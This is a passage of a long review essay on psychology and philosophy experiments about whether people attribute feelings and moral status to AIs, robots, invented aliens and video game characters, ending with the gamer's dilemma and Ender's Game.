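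Participants imagined living in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on an hour-long video call. She is warm, a little shy at first, and talks about her life and her dreams. Only after the call do they learn that she is an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, the extent to which Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human had real feelings. Caviola recalled average scores of close to 100 for the human, a little less for the chimpanzee, about 45 for the ant and about 10 for ChatGPT.

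The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the story. Each of the first five keeps what the previous ones added.

| What participants imagined | Emma's average rating |
|---|---|
| A single video call | Slightly above ChatGPT |
| All experts also agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| Participants also see her every day for a year and form a strong bond | Somewhat higher, still below the ant |
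| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| She also has a robotic body indistinguishable from a human one | About level with the ant |
| She is a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons replaced one by one with chips | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The fourth version closely resembles Allen's digital humans. Even with a copied human brain, the agreement of every expert and a year of friendship, Emma ranked slightly below an ant. Participants in the second version had already either disagreed with a unanimous verdict from philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers or could not believe that such a verdict would ever come. Real experts are more open to the idea of conscious computer systems. Most of those surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought such systems were possible in principle.

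Because the details accumulate in a fixed order, the experiment does not show how much each would matter alone. The brain copy might have raised the ratings more if participants had not already heard from the experts. The final version also changes several things at once: Emma was born human, keeps her biological body except for the brain, shares the participant's childhood memories, and confirms at each stage of the surgery that she feels the same.

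Ladak and Caviola report that this gradual transition had the largest effect. This may be because people care whether someone was once human, which would support the view that the category "human" has a special influence. But the story also gives participants better evidence that the friend is conscious. They know that she had feelings before the surgery, so to deny that she has them afterwards, they have to suppose that her feelings faded while she went on insisting that they had not. To separate these explanations, participants would need to compare her with a friend they knew equally well who had always been a machine.

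Participants again disagreed sharply. Many gave the more advanced versions of Emma very low ratings and many others gave them very high ones, so "about as much feeling as an ant" is an average of opposed opinions. Caviola also warned that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about technology that does not exist yet. Participants imagined a year of friendship in a few seconds, and a real one might change their minds much more.

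The ratings of Emma measure mind attribution, not moral concern. They make it more likely that disbelief is a large part of why harm ratings were low in Allen's study, but they cannot show whether people who believe Emma has feelings would think hurting her is as bad as hurting a human.

### Describing behaviour and leaving feelings open

In the conjoint experiment, people chose between descriptions of AIs with randomly varied features. Ladak and colleagues described only what each AI did, without stipulating that it had feelings, because they realised that some participants would think it impossible for an AI to feel pain. An AI could "express emotions", for instance, and participants could decide for themselves whether it had any.

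The researchers defined artificial beings broadly, giving virtual copies of human brains, robots and problem-solving programs as examples. Each participant saw 13 pairs of AIs and chose which AI in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied in seven features, selected at random from a list of 11.

Participants were 23.7 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" than one that did not do so at all. The corresponding figure was 22.1 for expressing emotions, 18.4 for recognising them and 17.6 for cooperating with humans. A humanlike body added 15.9 points compared with no body, and a robotic body added 6.6. Trying to avoid damage, the feature on the list closest to a sign of pain, added only 12.2 points.

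The order of these effects fits poorly with the view that concern depends only on perceived suffering. A being's ability to tell right from wrong is weak evidence of whether it can be hurt, and its purpose is even weaker evidence. Yet participants were 8.2 percentage points less likely to choose an AI made for scientific experiments than one made for companionship, and 11.5 points less likely to choose one made for entertainment. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and care about it only if it means well.

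A defender of the suffering view could point out that a simple robot vacuum cleaner also avoids damage, so this behaviour is weak evidence of pain. An AI's moral judgement may suggest a rich inner life, from which people infer that the AI can suffer. The researchers doubt that such inferences explain the effect of the humanlike body, because the descriptions already included other signs of a mind, but those signs did not settle whether the AI felt anything. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked AIs whose features made them seem more human. They could have meant that these AIs seemed to have humanlike feelings, or only that they resembled humans in other ways.

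Participants also had to choose one AI from each pair, so someone who thought no AI could be wronged would still have picked the more humanlike one 13 times. The percentages therefore show which AIs people would protect first, but participants may have cared very little about any of them.

### What the public believes about sentient AI

Public surveys mostly cover AI in general and seldom cover copies of human brains. The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey has tracked American opinion since 2021. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report the survey's results from November and December 2024, based on a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults. Of these, 17 per cent believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 per cent did not and 38 per cent were unsure. When asked whether sentient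 robots or AIs were possible, 35 per cent said yes, 25 per cent said no and 40 per cent were unsure.

Other surveys differ widely on whether people think AI could be conscious. Caviola told PRISM that only about 23 per cent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, rising to 30 per cent by 2034 and 60 per cent by 2100. The median estimate that they never would was 25 per cent.

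The form of the question probably explains much of this. A respondent who has no idea what to think can choose "not sure" if that is an option, but if she has to give a probability for the year 2100, she may answer with something near 50 per cent. The word used for the mental state also matters. Dreksler and colleagues note that people may be more sceptical when a question emphasises pleasure and pain than when it asks about experience more broadly, which fits Sytsma and Machery's finding that laypeople will say a robot sees red but not that it feels pain. Allen's question about suffering and the question about Emma's feelings would both prompt that scepticism. It is also easier to grant that some AI may be conscious one day than to believe that a particular one is.

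In the representative samples, the share of Americans who favoured a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. Some supporters may want to avoid creating beings that suffer, but a wish to protect humans would explain their answers equally well. The wording of the question matters here too. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only 31 per cent of the public agreed with an outright government ban on AI systems with subjective experience, while 41 per cent disagreed.

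Pauketat and colleagues also put their questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, the online recruitment platform that supplied the participants for Allen's study, the conjoint experiment and the public half of the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. The Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI than the representative one, and expressed less moral concern for AI. Demographic differences explained only about 4 per cent of the gap in concern, so researchers cannot correct for it just by reweighting their samples. The American public may therefore care somewhat more about digital humans than a harm rating of 44.4 implies. The difference between digital humans and chimpanzees is less likely to depend on the platform, because the same people rated both.

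## Whether harm changes the belief in a mind

Most explanations of these experiments assume that people first decide whether a being can suffer and then judge how bad it is to harm it. The order could be reversed. Someone who reads about an injury may conclude that the injured being can suffer, and someone who wants to use a machine may decide that it feels nothing. Either habit would make beliefs about suffering correlate with moral concern, even if the beliefs didn't influence the concern.

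### Stabbing a robot called George

In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) ran five experiments on how harming a victim affects the mind people attribute to it. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the stories participants read, including one about Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state who could not feel pain. Some participants read that her nurse looked after her properly. Others read that the nurse unplugged her food supply every night, hoping Ann would starve, because a relative named in Ann's will had promised the nurse money.

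Participants then rated Ann's awareness, her ability to feel pain and her agency (her capacity to plan and act). Those who read that the nurse was starving her attributed more mind to her. Participants also attributed more mind to a corpse when a mortician violated it, and to George, a "highly complex social robot", when his caretaker stabbed a scalpel into his sensors. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, they thought the victims more capable of hunger, self-control and planning for the future, as well as pain. Being stabbed is no evidence that a robot can plan, so participants could not reasonably have inferred this from the story.

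Ward and colleagues favour an explanation based on Gray, Young and Waytz's (2012) theory of moral judgement. Gray, Young and Waytz argue that nobody can observe another mind directly, so the existence of other minds is a matter of perception. In their theory, people understand a wrongful act as involving an agent who intends it and a patient who feels it. When a story contains an obvious wrongdoer, readers supply the missing victim by assuming that whatever he attacked can feel, which psychologists call dyadic completion. This explanation fits the finding that accidental harm did not have the same effect as deliberate harm.

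The fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants who read that a boss physically abused Sharon, an ordinary conscious woman, rated her as less able to feel pain and as having less mind overall than participants who read that he behaved normally. Dyadic completion can explain why the ratings did not rise, since Sharon already had a mind, but not why they fell. Ward and colleagues attribute the fall to dehumanisation, in which people deny victims some of their humanity.

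The starting ratings might also explain these changes. Ratings of a robot start near the bottom of the scale and ratings of a woman near the top, so George's had more room to rise and Sharon's had more room to fall. If the shocking story only made readers less sure of their answers, both ratings would move towards the middle.

### Smaller effects in later studies

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the robot experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024). They gave 429 people the original story about stabbing or oiling George, and 677 others a revised one. In each experiment, half the participants read that George could detect and show emotions, and the other half read that he had no emotional abilities. Everyone rated on a seven-point scale whether he could feel pain.

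In the first experiment, the stabbing raised the average rating from 2.61 to 2.95 for the emotional George and from 1.84 to 2.09 for the unemotional one. In the second, the ratings rose from 2.14 to 2.73 and from 1.34 to 1.57, respectively. The overall effects (Cohen's d of about 0.24 and 0.29) were smaller than the smallest effect Ward and colleagues reported (0.38). All the averages were well below the midpoint, so most people who read about the stabbing still denied, though less firmly, that George felt pain.

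The broader claim, that harm makes people see a whole mind, did not replicate. Ratings of 18 other capacities, from fear to making plans, were almost identical whether or not Dr Richardson, the caretaker, stabbed George. Wieringa and colleagues argue that two opposing effects cancelled out. In their mediation analysis, harm raised mind attribution by making people think George could feel pain, but also lowered it in some other way, which they suggest may be dehumanisation.

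A simpler reading, that the stabbing affected only the answer about pain, is enough to explain the data. People who think a robot can feel pain usually also credit it with other capacities, so the analysis would predict a rise in those too. If no rise appeared, the analysis would report a negative effect of the same size to offset the prediction. The estimates resemble this pattern: +0.13 and −0.18 in the first experiment, and +0.20 and −0.21 in the second.

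The same experiments give a reason to doubt that beliefs about pain cause concern. Describing George as emotional raised the pain ratings by roughly 0.8 points in the first experiment and one point in the second, more than twice as much as stabbing him did. Yet the description had no statistically significant effect on how wrong people thought the stabbing was. On average they judged it more wrong when George was described as emotional, so there may have been a small effect. But participants condemned the stabbing even when they read that George had no emotional abilities. In the original story, Dr Richardson envied the robot's creator, so readers could have objected because he damaged another man's work. But they still condemned him in the revised story, where he had built George himself.

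### Injured avatars

In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) used pictures instead of written stories, so participants didn't have to imagine the victim. Each of the 253 participants saw a computer-made human or robotic face, with or without a severe burn on one side. In front of the face, a hand held out either a taser or a flower. This design separated visible injury from malicious intent, which Ward's stories had combined.

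The burn raised mind attribution, but the taser did not. This is hard to reconcile with an account in which the wrongdoer's malice makes readers look for a victim, though Küster and Swiderska point out that a kind gesture also needs someone to receive it. Tanibe and colleagues (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, likewise found that people attributed more mind to a robot after imagining helping it. Dyadic completion can accommodate both results, but then it is not specific to harm.

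Küster and Swiderska conclude that the burn had a similar effect on both kinds of face, because the statistical test found no significant difference between the two. But on a seven-point scale, the burn raised the robotic face's average ratings by 0.28 points beside the taser and 0.16 beside the flower, while it raised the human face's by 0.23 beside the taser and 1.32 beside the flower. Most of the overall effect therefore came from people who saw a burned human face being offered a flower, and the evidence that an injury leads people to see a mind in a robot is weak. Their earlier experiment, published in 2018, did find the effect with injured faces that they had altered to look robotic.

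Participants also attributed more mind to the human avatar when it was injured, whereas they had attributed less to Sharon when she was harmed. This may be because they did not regard an avatar as fully human, since even its unburned version scored only a little above the midpoint. Another explanation may be that seeing a wound arouses sympathy that reading about abuse does not. The burn also increased participants' empathy for the face, and this increase accounted for about as much of the rise in mind attribution as beliefs about pain did.

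### Robots that die in mines

Nobody was harmed in the experiments on robot shop assistants. De Freitas and colleagues added a sixth, preregistered study in which the robots died. The 519 participants in the final sample imagined robots that were indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally", and watched a lifelike AI-generated video of one introducing itself. A control group learned nothing more. A second group read that the robots' parts wore out over time until they died, so the researchers could check whether any mention of death changed the answers. A third group read that people sent the robots into radioactive mines, where radiation killed them early.

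Participants then rated the robots' grasp of harm, which covered whether a robot would understand that it was being harmed and could reflect on its own existence. They also rated whether it would be wrong to harm, exploit or coerce the robot, or let it die, when this was avoidable. Both scales ran from 0 to 100.

| What participants read about the robots | Grasp of harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
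| Indistinguishable from humans | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| They also wear out and eventually die | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| They also die early in hazardous mines | 40.1 | 35.3 |

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the drop to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct. They compare it to the "meat paradox", in which people who love animals also eat them, and can ease the conflict by deciding that the animals they eat have simpler minds. In a 2011 study they cite, people thought kangaroos less capable of suffering when the researchers called them food animals. Robots that die in mines spare human miners, and people can accept this more comfortably if they believe the robots do not understand what is happening to them.

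Milgram's obedient participants had a much stronger motive of this kind than participants in the mine study, who had not sent anyone into the mine. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether participants in the mine study felt any discomfort, so dissonance is an interpretation of the ratings. A participant could also have reasoned that a robot that fully understood its situation would refuse to enter the mine.

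Denial of mind also explains less of the result than the theory implies. Moral concern was 15.8 points lower in the mine group than in the control group, but lower ratings for grasp of harm accounted for only 4.2 of those points in the mediation analysis. Concern was also 14.2 points lower than in the group whose robots wore out, and the lower ratings accounted for 5.0 of those points. About two thirds or more of the fall in concern therefore came from something else. Participants may have judged the robots' deaths less wrong because they thought people would otherwise have to go into the mines. They could have reasoned this way while fully believing that the robots understood harm.

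### Who benefits from the harm

Reading that George was stabbed made people slightly more willing to believe that he felt pain, while reading about robots sent into mines made people doubt that the robots understood harm. The two results are compatible because the stories differ in several ways. George is a single named victim, his attacker acts out of spite, and readers give up nothing by pitying him. The mining robots are anonymous, nobody wants them to suffer, and people benefit from their deaths.

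The absence of malice could explain why the mines did not increase mind attribution, but not why they reduced it. The benefit to humans can explain the reduction, but it cannot explain every case in which people attribute less mind to a victim, because readers gained nothing from the abuse of Sharon.

Ward and colleagues' explanation is that harm makes people see more mind in beings that seem to have little and less mind in beings that seem to have a lot. The miners were described as mentally indistinguishable from humans, so harm might lower their ratings, as it did Sharon's. But participants in the control group rated the miners' grasp of harm at 47 out of 100, so it is unclear whether this account predicts a rise or a fall. And people saw more mind in the human avatars when they were burned, although these avatars started with far more of it than the robotic ones.

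The beneficiary explanation is the more plausible one for the mines, but testing it would require an experiment in which the same robots die in the same way, either for something the participants need or for their owner's amusement. Suffering ratings rose slightly after the chatbot game, in which players could profit from the harm, and this is weak evidence against the explanation. But the average rating includes players who refused the money, the chatbot's pleas may have raised it, and players who caused harm for five cents had little to justify.

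### Saving aliens from a fire

To find out whether belief causes concern, researchers need to change what people believe about a mind before anyone harms it. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues did this in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, in three experiments with 652 adults in total. They presented pairs of invented alien species, so that participants would have no existing opinions about them. In the second and third experiments, the two species in a pair differed in a single respect. In one pair, only one species could tell apart very similar things, such as two close shades of red.

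A fire then threatens a group from each species, and the participant can save only one group. Afterwards the participant rates how conscious each species is. The researchers deliberately left "conscious" undefined.

The number of aliens in the fire depended on earlier participants' choices, a technique called a staircase. The first person in a chain chose between saving ten aliens that could tell the shades apart and ten that could not. If she saved the aliens that could, the next person chose between ten of them and 11 of the others. If she saved the others, the next person chose between ten and nine. Each choice moved the number of aliens that could not tell the shades apart up or down by one, and after enough people it hovered around the point where half would save each group. If participants cared only about saving as many lives as possible, it would stay close to ten.

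The table shows the average for each feature in the second experiment, based on two chains with 212 people in total and excluding the first ten steps.

| Feature of the ten aliens that the other species lacked | Number of others that balanced the ten |
|---|---|
| Tell very similar objects apart | 16.2 |
| Learn to link a light with a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Remove dirt from their forehead after seeing it in a mirror | 12.6 |
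| DNA made of the same building blocks as ours | 12.2 |
| Left and right eyes, instead of upper and lower | 11.1 |
| Red blood instead of yellow | 10.9 |
| Two hand-like limbs instead of five | 10.1 |
| Hide when caught stealing | 9.7 |

So about half of the participants would let 16 aliens die to save ten with sharper sight. The features that most increased consciousness ratings generally also had the most influence on participants' choices in the fire. The correlation was 0.73 across all eight features, and 0.99 when Mazor and colleagues left out the mirror and the hiding, which they regard as signs of self-awareness. The preregistered third experiment, with 390 people, had much the same results.

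This is good evidence that learning what a being can do changes how much people value its life. It is less certain whether this happens because people change their minds about how conscious the being is. An alien with sharper sight is also more capable, and people may value ability for its own sake. Aliens that hid after a theft seemed more conscious (by 8.2 points out of 100), but participants were no keener to save them, so believing that a being is more conscious is not enough to make people value its life more. Participants may have liked the hiders less, although both species stole.

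The experiments also did not compare a being that could suffer with one that could not. The closest comparison was between two species in the first experiment. Both had good and bad moods and disliked the cold, but only one would endure the cold to reach sweeter berries and avoided angry faces when in a bad mood. We can learn little about sentience from the result, 10 aliens against 12, especially since each chain in that experiment had only 10 people.

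### How much of the effect of biology runs through belief

Participants gave extra weight to aliens with humanlike DNA and, to a lesser extent, red blood. They may have favoured their own kind of body, or they may have taken humanlike biology as a sign of consciousness. Mazor and colleagues say in their abstract that beliefs about consciousness "partly explain" the moral significance of biological similarity.

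The evidence for this is that participants who saved the aliens with humanlike DNA thought them more conscious than the other species, while participants who saved the other species saw no difference between the two. But participants rated consciousness after choosing whom to save. Those who had just let the humanlike aliens burn had a reason to say that they were no more conscious than the other species, the same motive De Freitas and colleagues see in the mine study. Mazor and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and add that a third factor, such as a religious conviction, could lead people both to favour humanlike beings and to think them conscious.

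A separate preregistered experiment tested whether belief in consciousness mediates the effect of biology and found no evidence that it does. This result does not rule out mediation, but "partly explain" still claims more than the results support, and nobody can yet say what percentage of the biology effect is due to belief.

### Interpreting the correlation

If the belief view is right, people who are sure that a chatbot can suffer should be less willing to hurt it than people who are sure that it cannot. But this correlation between mind attribution and moral concern would also appear if people inferred suffering from the wrongness of an act, or denied suffering to excuse one. The first habit raises ratings of mind and the second lowers them, but both tie a person's ratings of mind to their ratings of wrongness. Both would therefore make the slope between suffering and harm in Allen's survey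 steeper than the true effect of changing someone's beliefs.

Harm's effects on belief in a mind are small compared with the differences they would need to explain. Stabbing George changed pain ratings by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the mines changed ratings of the robots' grasp of harm by seven or eight points out of 100. The label "robot" in the pharmacy study had a far larger effect, even though nobody had harmed the woman in the photograph, so there was no harm to excuse. People's low opinion of machine minds must therefore come mostly from what they think machines are.

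Better evidence that belief causes concern comes from experiments that change what people are told and then measure their moral judgments. Besides their own results, Mazor and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan, in which people who learned that an animal or alien was more intelligent were less willing to say that eating it was acceptable. That study changed beliefs about intelligence, though, which is different from sentience. In an experiment that did change beliefs about pain, by giving George emotions, people's judgments of how wrong it was to stab him hardly changed.

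## Violence against video game characters

Someone playing a shooting game may kill hundreds of humanlike characters in an evening without being bothered by it. Knowing that the characters feel nothing cannot be the whole reason, although most players give that explanation in interviews, according to Hartmann's *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model*. Many players feel uneasy about shooting virtual children or committing virtual rape, even though they know just as well that those victims feel nothing.

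Hartmann thinks a character with eyes, a face and responsive movements makes players feel they are facing a living being, much as an alief would. He thinks the game then gives them reasons why killing it is acceptable, an idea he borrows from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Bandura's term "moral disengagement" covers the ways people stop applying their moral standards to their own actions, such as appealing to a higher cause, blaming the victim or seeing them as less than human. Hartmann and his colleagues looked for these devices in 14 top-ranked first-person shooters, games in which the player sees through the eyes of an armed character. The most common were distorting the effects of violence, dehumanising the enemy and giving the player a just cause.

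### Guilt after defending a torture camp

*It's Okay to Shoot a Character* (Hartmann and Vorderer, 2010) tested the theory in two experiments. In the second, participants played a modified level of the shooter *Operation Flashpoint*. An opening film showed a camp where paramilitary soldiers tortured and murdered innocent people. The researchers then assigned each participant at random to play a United Nations soldier attacking the camp or a paramilitary soldier defending it. Both groups shot at simulated human soldiers, but those defending the camp felt guiltier.

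Other features of the game mattered less than the theory predicts. Giving opponents a nonhuman appearance did not reduce guilt in the first experiment, and distorting the consequences of the violence did not reduce it in the second. Hartmann and Vorderer also reported that the opponents' blameworthiness made no difference. In a later review, Hartmann wrote that players felt guiltier about shooting opponents who had committed only a minor offence, so the finding of no difference is uncertain.

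Participants who framed the situation as "just a game" or "just an experiment" felt less guilt, but this does not mean that reminding players it was a game would have removed their guilt. The researchers seem to have varied only the cause the player fought for and how the game portrayed consequences, which suggests that they asked participants about the framing rather than assigning it. If so, some participants may have thought of it as just a game because they already felt little guilt. Others may have told themselves it was just a game because they felt guilty, as some of Slater's participants did, which would make the framing look less effective than it was. To settle the question, researchers would have to remind a random half of the players that they are playing a game.

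### Later experiments

*Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive* (Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with American students. Some played for about ten minutes as a terrorist or a UN soldier. Others wrote a short paragraph about a time they had felt guilty or about an ordinary day. All then rated how much regret they felt, how sorry they were about something they had done and how strongly they felt they had done something wrong.

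| | Average guilt | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Played the game | 4.55 (terrorist) | 3.24 (UN soldier) |
| Wrote about a memory | 5.79 (a time they felt guilty) | 3.75 (an ordinary day) |

The gap in guilt between players who fought as terrorists and those who fought as UN soldiers was medium-sized (d = 0.51), though with 68 players in the analysis, the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. The researchers excluded 30 of the original 98 players because they could not correctly say which side they had fought on. This was reasonable, because a player who thinks he is working for the UN has no cause to feel guilty. But players who felt bad about their role were probably more likely to remember it, so the exclusions may have made the effect look larger.

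Participants who played as terrorists also reported only 0.8 points more guilt than people who had described an ordinary day. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Participants were not asked what they felt guilty about, and students apparently feel a fair amount of guilt at any given time.

In Ahn, Grizzard and Lee's *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?* (2021), 101 participants played the same chapter of *Heavy Rain*, in which Scott Shelby questions the mother of a murder victim until she cries. Beforehand, half read that Shelby was a detective hired by a victim's family, and half that he was the murderer posing as a detective. Players who thought worse of Shelby felt guiltier, but the backstory's indirect effect on guilt, through players' opinion of him, was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). If a larger study confirmed this effect,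 it would show that a player's guilt can rise even when the mistreated character says and does the same things.

Other results suggest that guilt does depend on the victim. In an experiment that Hartmann describes, participants felt guiltier about shooting characters when they knew the characters' names, jobs, family status and preferences, especially if the participants were more empathic. In *Cognitive Load in Video Games*, Krcmar and Eden found that players who saw more "human essence" in the characters also felt guiltier. People can also feel bad without having done anything. In Wagener and Melzer's online experiment with 313 people (*Game Violence and Moral Distress*, 2024), watching a violent game clip or reading a violent text caused more moral distress than watching a non-violent video.

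Players tend to feel less of this guilt as they play more. Hartmann and Vorderer found less of it among players who already knew the game. In *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt* (2017), Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues had people play a violent game over several days. The players came to feel less guilty, even when they played a game that was new to them. They may have stopped responding to the characters as if they were alive, or got used to an unpleasant feeling.

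### Guilt inside the story

Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2019), in *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*, objects that players who shoot torturers are not morally disengaging. Moral disengagement means misrepresenting a wrong act to oneself as acceptable, as a propagandist does when he calls innocent people vermin. A zombie game doesn't misdescribe anyone, because the zombies in its story really are mindless and do attack. On his view, players acting as UN soldiers feel little guilt because they have done nothing wrong in the story.

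This seems right, and it changes what the experiments show about belief. A player who defends the camp knows that it isn't real. His guilt depends on knowing that, in the story, he is killing decent human beings to protect torturers, so he can feel guilty without believing that the characters are real people. This also explains why justification could matter more than appearance, since a player who only responded automatically to human shapes would have felt much the same on either side.

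### The gamer's dilemma

Guilt is a feeling, and a player who feels guilty may have done nothing wrong. Luck (2009), in *The gamer’s dilemma*, asks whether the usual defence of game violence works. He notes that virtual murder "scarcely raises an eyebrow", and that some people would call it no more unethical than taking a pawn in chess. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. An act in a video game is morally permissible if it harms no one.
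2. Virtual murder harms no one, because its victims are computer-controlled characters.
3. So virtual murder is permissible.
4. Virtual child abuse also harms no one, because no actual child is involved.
5. So virtual child abuse is permissible.

Most people accept the third statement and reject the fifth, so they must give up one of these judgements or find a morally relevant difference between the two acts. The second premise would be false if the characters were conscious, a case the next section covers. If they are not conscious, the weak point is the first premise. Rejecting it does not make virtual murder wrong, but "nobody gets hurt" would no longer be enough to defend it.

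Experiments on fiction suggest that people make this sort of distinction. *Imagining wrong* reports that a fictional setting softens people's condemnation of harm more than their condemnation of "impurity", meaning acts people find degrading or disgusting. It attributes the difference partly to what people infer about character. They take a fictional impure act as a sign that someone has poor moral character and as a possible cause of it. The last of its five experiments, with 484 participants, also considered whether people assume that the person desires the act. Child abuse is both harmful and, to most people, disgusting, so these results fit Luck's dilemma but don't test it exactly.

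One reply, which Hartmann attributes to Garry Young and Monica Whitty, is that players accept a virtual act if society at least occasionally permits its real counterpart. Killing is sometimes permitted, as in war, while rape never is. This predicts players' reactions quite well, but it is weaker as a solution to the dilemma, because murder means unjustified killing, which society doesn't permit either. Many killings in games aren't virtual murder in this sense. If we compare child abuse with shooting bystanders for fun, intuitions about the two may be closer than they first seem. Players did object to a mission in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* that has them take part in massacring civilians at an airport.

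IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* explains that the philosopher Christopher Bartel argues virtual child abuse may differ from virtual murder because it is child pornography. This difference is real, but the usual case against child pornography is that making it abuses children, which a computer-generated image need not do. Bartel therefore needs another reason why such images are wrong, one that also shows why depictions of murder are acceptable.

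Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, argues that neither intuition holds in every case, because some virtual murders are impermissible and some virtual child abuse is permissible, depending on the context the game gives the act. For example, a game could depict abuse from a victim's point of view to show how an abuser gains a child's trust. People who hear only the words "virtual child abuse" probably imagine a game that offers it as entertainment. *Splintering the gamer's dilemma* (2020) argues that the labels "virtual murder" and "virtual child abuse" create very different expectations, including about motive. We expect someone who kills in a game to want to win, but someone who abuses a virtual child to want the abuse itself.

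One can also accept that virtual murder is wrong. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* does so without claiming that games damage players' characters or change their behaviour. A serious objection is that this view would condemn what millions of people do for fun, along with a good deal of children's play.

### Wrongness without a victim

If virtual child abuse is wrong although it harms no child, something other than harm to the victim must make it wrong. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, and under each one an act against a game character can be wrong even if the character has no moral status.

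On a virtue account, the morality of virtual violence depends on the player's character. A man who tortures virtual prisoners because he enjoys their screams has a cruel taste, and indulging it may strengthen it. Even if he never hurts a real person, it is bad to be someone who enjoys this. But players can do the same thing for different reasons. One may torture a prisoner to finish the level, another to find out how the story treats torturers, and a third because he likes it. On a virtue account, only the third is clearly at fault. The account therefore explains what is wrong with some players better than it shows that a kind of virtual act is wrong.

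Immanuel Kant believed that we owe duties only to rational beings, so a man who shoots his old dog when it can no longer work does not wrong the dog. But Kant thought that cruelty to animals dulls the sympathy we need in dealing with people, and that we therefore have an indirect duty to humanity to treat animals kindly. The argument extends easily to humanlike video game characters, which look much more like people than dogs do.

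Kant argued that cruelty to animals is wrong because it dulls our sympathy for people. A common objection is that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, and would be wrong even if the kicker never met another human being. This objection doesn't apply to game characters if they feel nothing, so in that respect Kant's argument fits them better than it fits animals. But the argument also requires that violence against characters actually dull sympathy for people. Someone who hurts a dog has to overcome sympathy for a creature that really suffers. A player may have nothing comparable to overcome, or may learn to ignore the cries of characters without learning to ignore those of people.

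The evidence that virtual violence affects how players respond to real people is weak. In one experiment, 89 young men with little gaming experience played either a highly violent or a non-violent version of the same game for seven hours over two weeks. Brain scans before and after showed no change in how the violent-game group responded to other people's pain. An experiment this short cannot rule out an effect of years of play. Doctoral research described by VU Amsterdam found that adolescents who had seen more antisocial media reacted with less empathy to people in pain, but less empathic adolescents may choose more violent media.

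Grizzard and colleagues suggest that playing a villain makes people more sensitive to morality, but their 2014 experiment gives this little support. Players who felt guiltier gave more weight to care (a correlation of 0.28) and fairness (0.35) in a questionnaire about their moral values, though this may be because people who care more about others feel guiltier. The researchers assigned roles at random, and playing the terrorist had almost no correlation with the weight given to care (0.07) or fairness (0.13). So there is little reason to expect ordinary game violence to make players more or less sensitive to morality.

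On an expressive account, virtual violence can be wrong because of what it expresses about real people. A game that awards points for hunting members of a persecuted minority insults that minority, even if none of its members ever learn of the game. Making a game out of child abuse treats the suffering of real children as entertainment. This account explains why it matters who the virtual victims are, even though none of them can feel anything. It also avoids the factual problem with Kant's argument, because an insult can be wrong without changing anyone's behaviour.

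However, an act in a game does not have a fixed meaning. In *September 12th*, a short game by Gonzalo Frasca, players can fire on cartoon terrorists and civilians. Other characters mourn the dead and may become terrorists themselves, so Frasca uses virtual killing to criticise real killing. It is also unclear whom a player insults when he plays alone. Perhaps the designer has expressed contempt by making the game, and the player shares that contempt by enjoying it. But then much of the wrong lies in what he enjoys, which makes the expressive account similar to the virtue account.

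### Disapproval and concern for the victim

Under all three accounts, someone can condemn an act against a game character without caring about the character. Ratings of wrongness can therefore overstate moral concern, just as ratings of blame can. They can also understate it, because a player can feel sorry for a frightened enemy soldier and still judge that, in the story, it was right to shoot him.

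Disapproval of the attacker may explain why people condemned the stabbing of the robot George even when they read that he had no emotional abilities. It may also have raised the harm ratings in Allen's survey. If so, participants cared even less about digital humans than those ratings suggest. Studies that observe behaviour have the same problem, since people who refused to hurt a chatbot often said they did not want to be that type of person.

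Researchers could separate objections to cruelty from concern for the simulated human by describing the same harm with nobody to blame for it. Suppose that a software fault leaves a simulated human screaming on a computer in an empty building, where no one will ever see or hear it. Someone who objects only to cruelty, or to the contempt it expresses, would have no objection, but someone who cares about the simulated human should want the program stopped and be willing to pay something to stop it.

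## Acting on a mistaken belief about the victim

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy wipes out an intelligent alien species while he thinks he is playing a simulation. Earth's military expects the aliens to invade again, and it trains Ender Wiggin from the age of six to command its fleet. In what he takes for another practice battle, he destroys the aliens' home planet with a weapon that disintegrates matter. The officers watching him know that the fleet and the planet are real, and they thank God when he wins.

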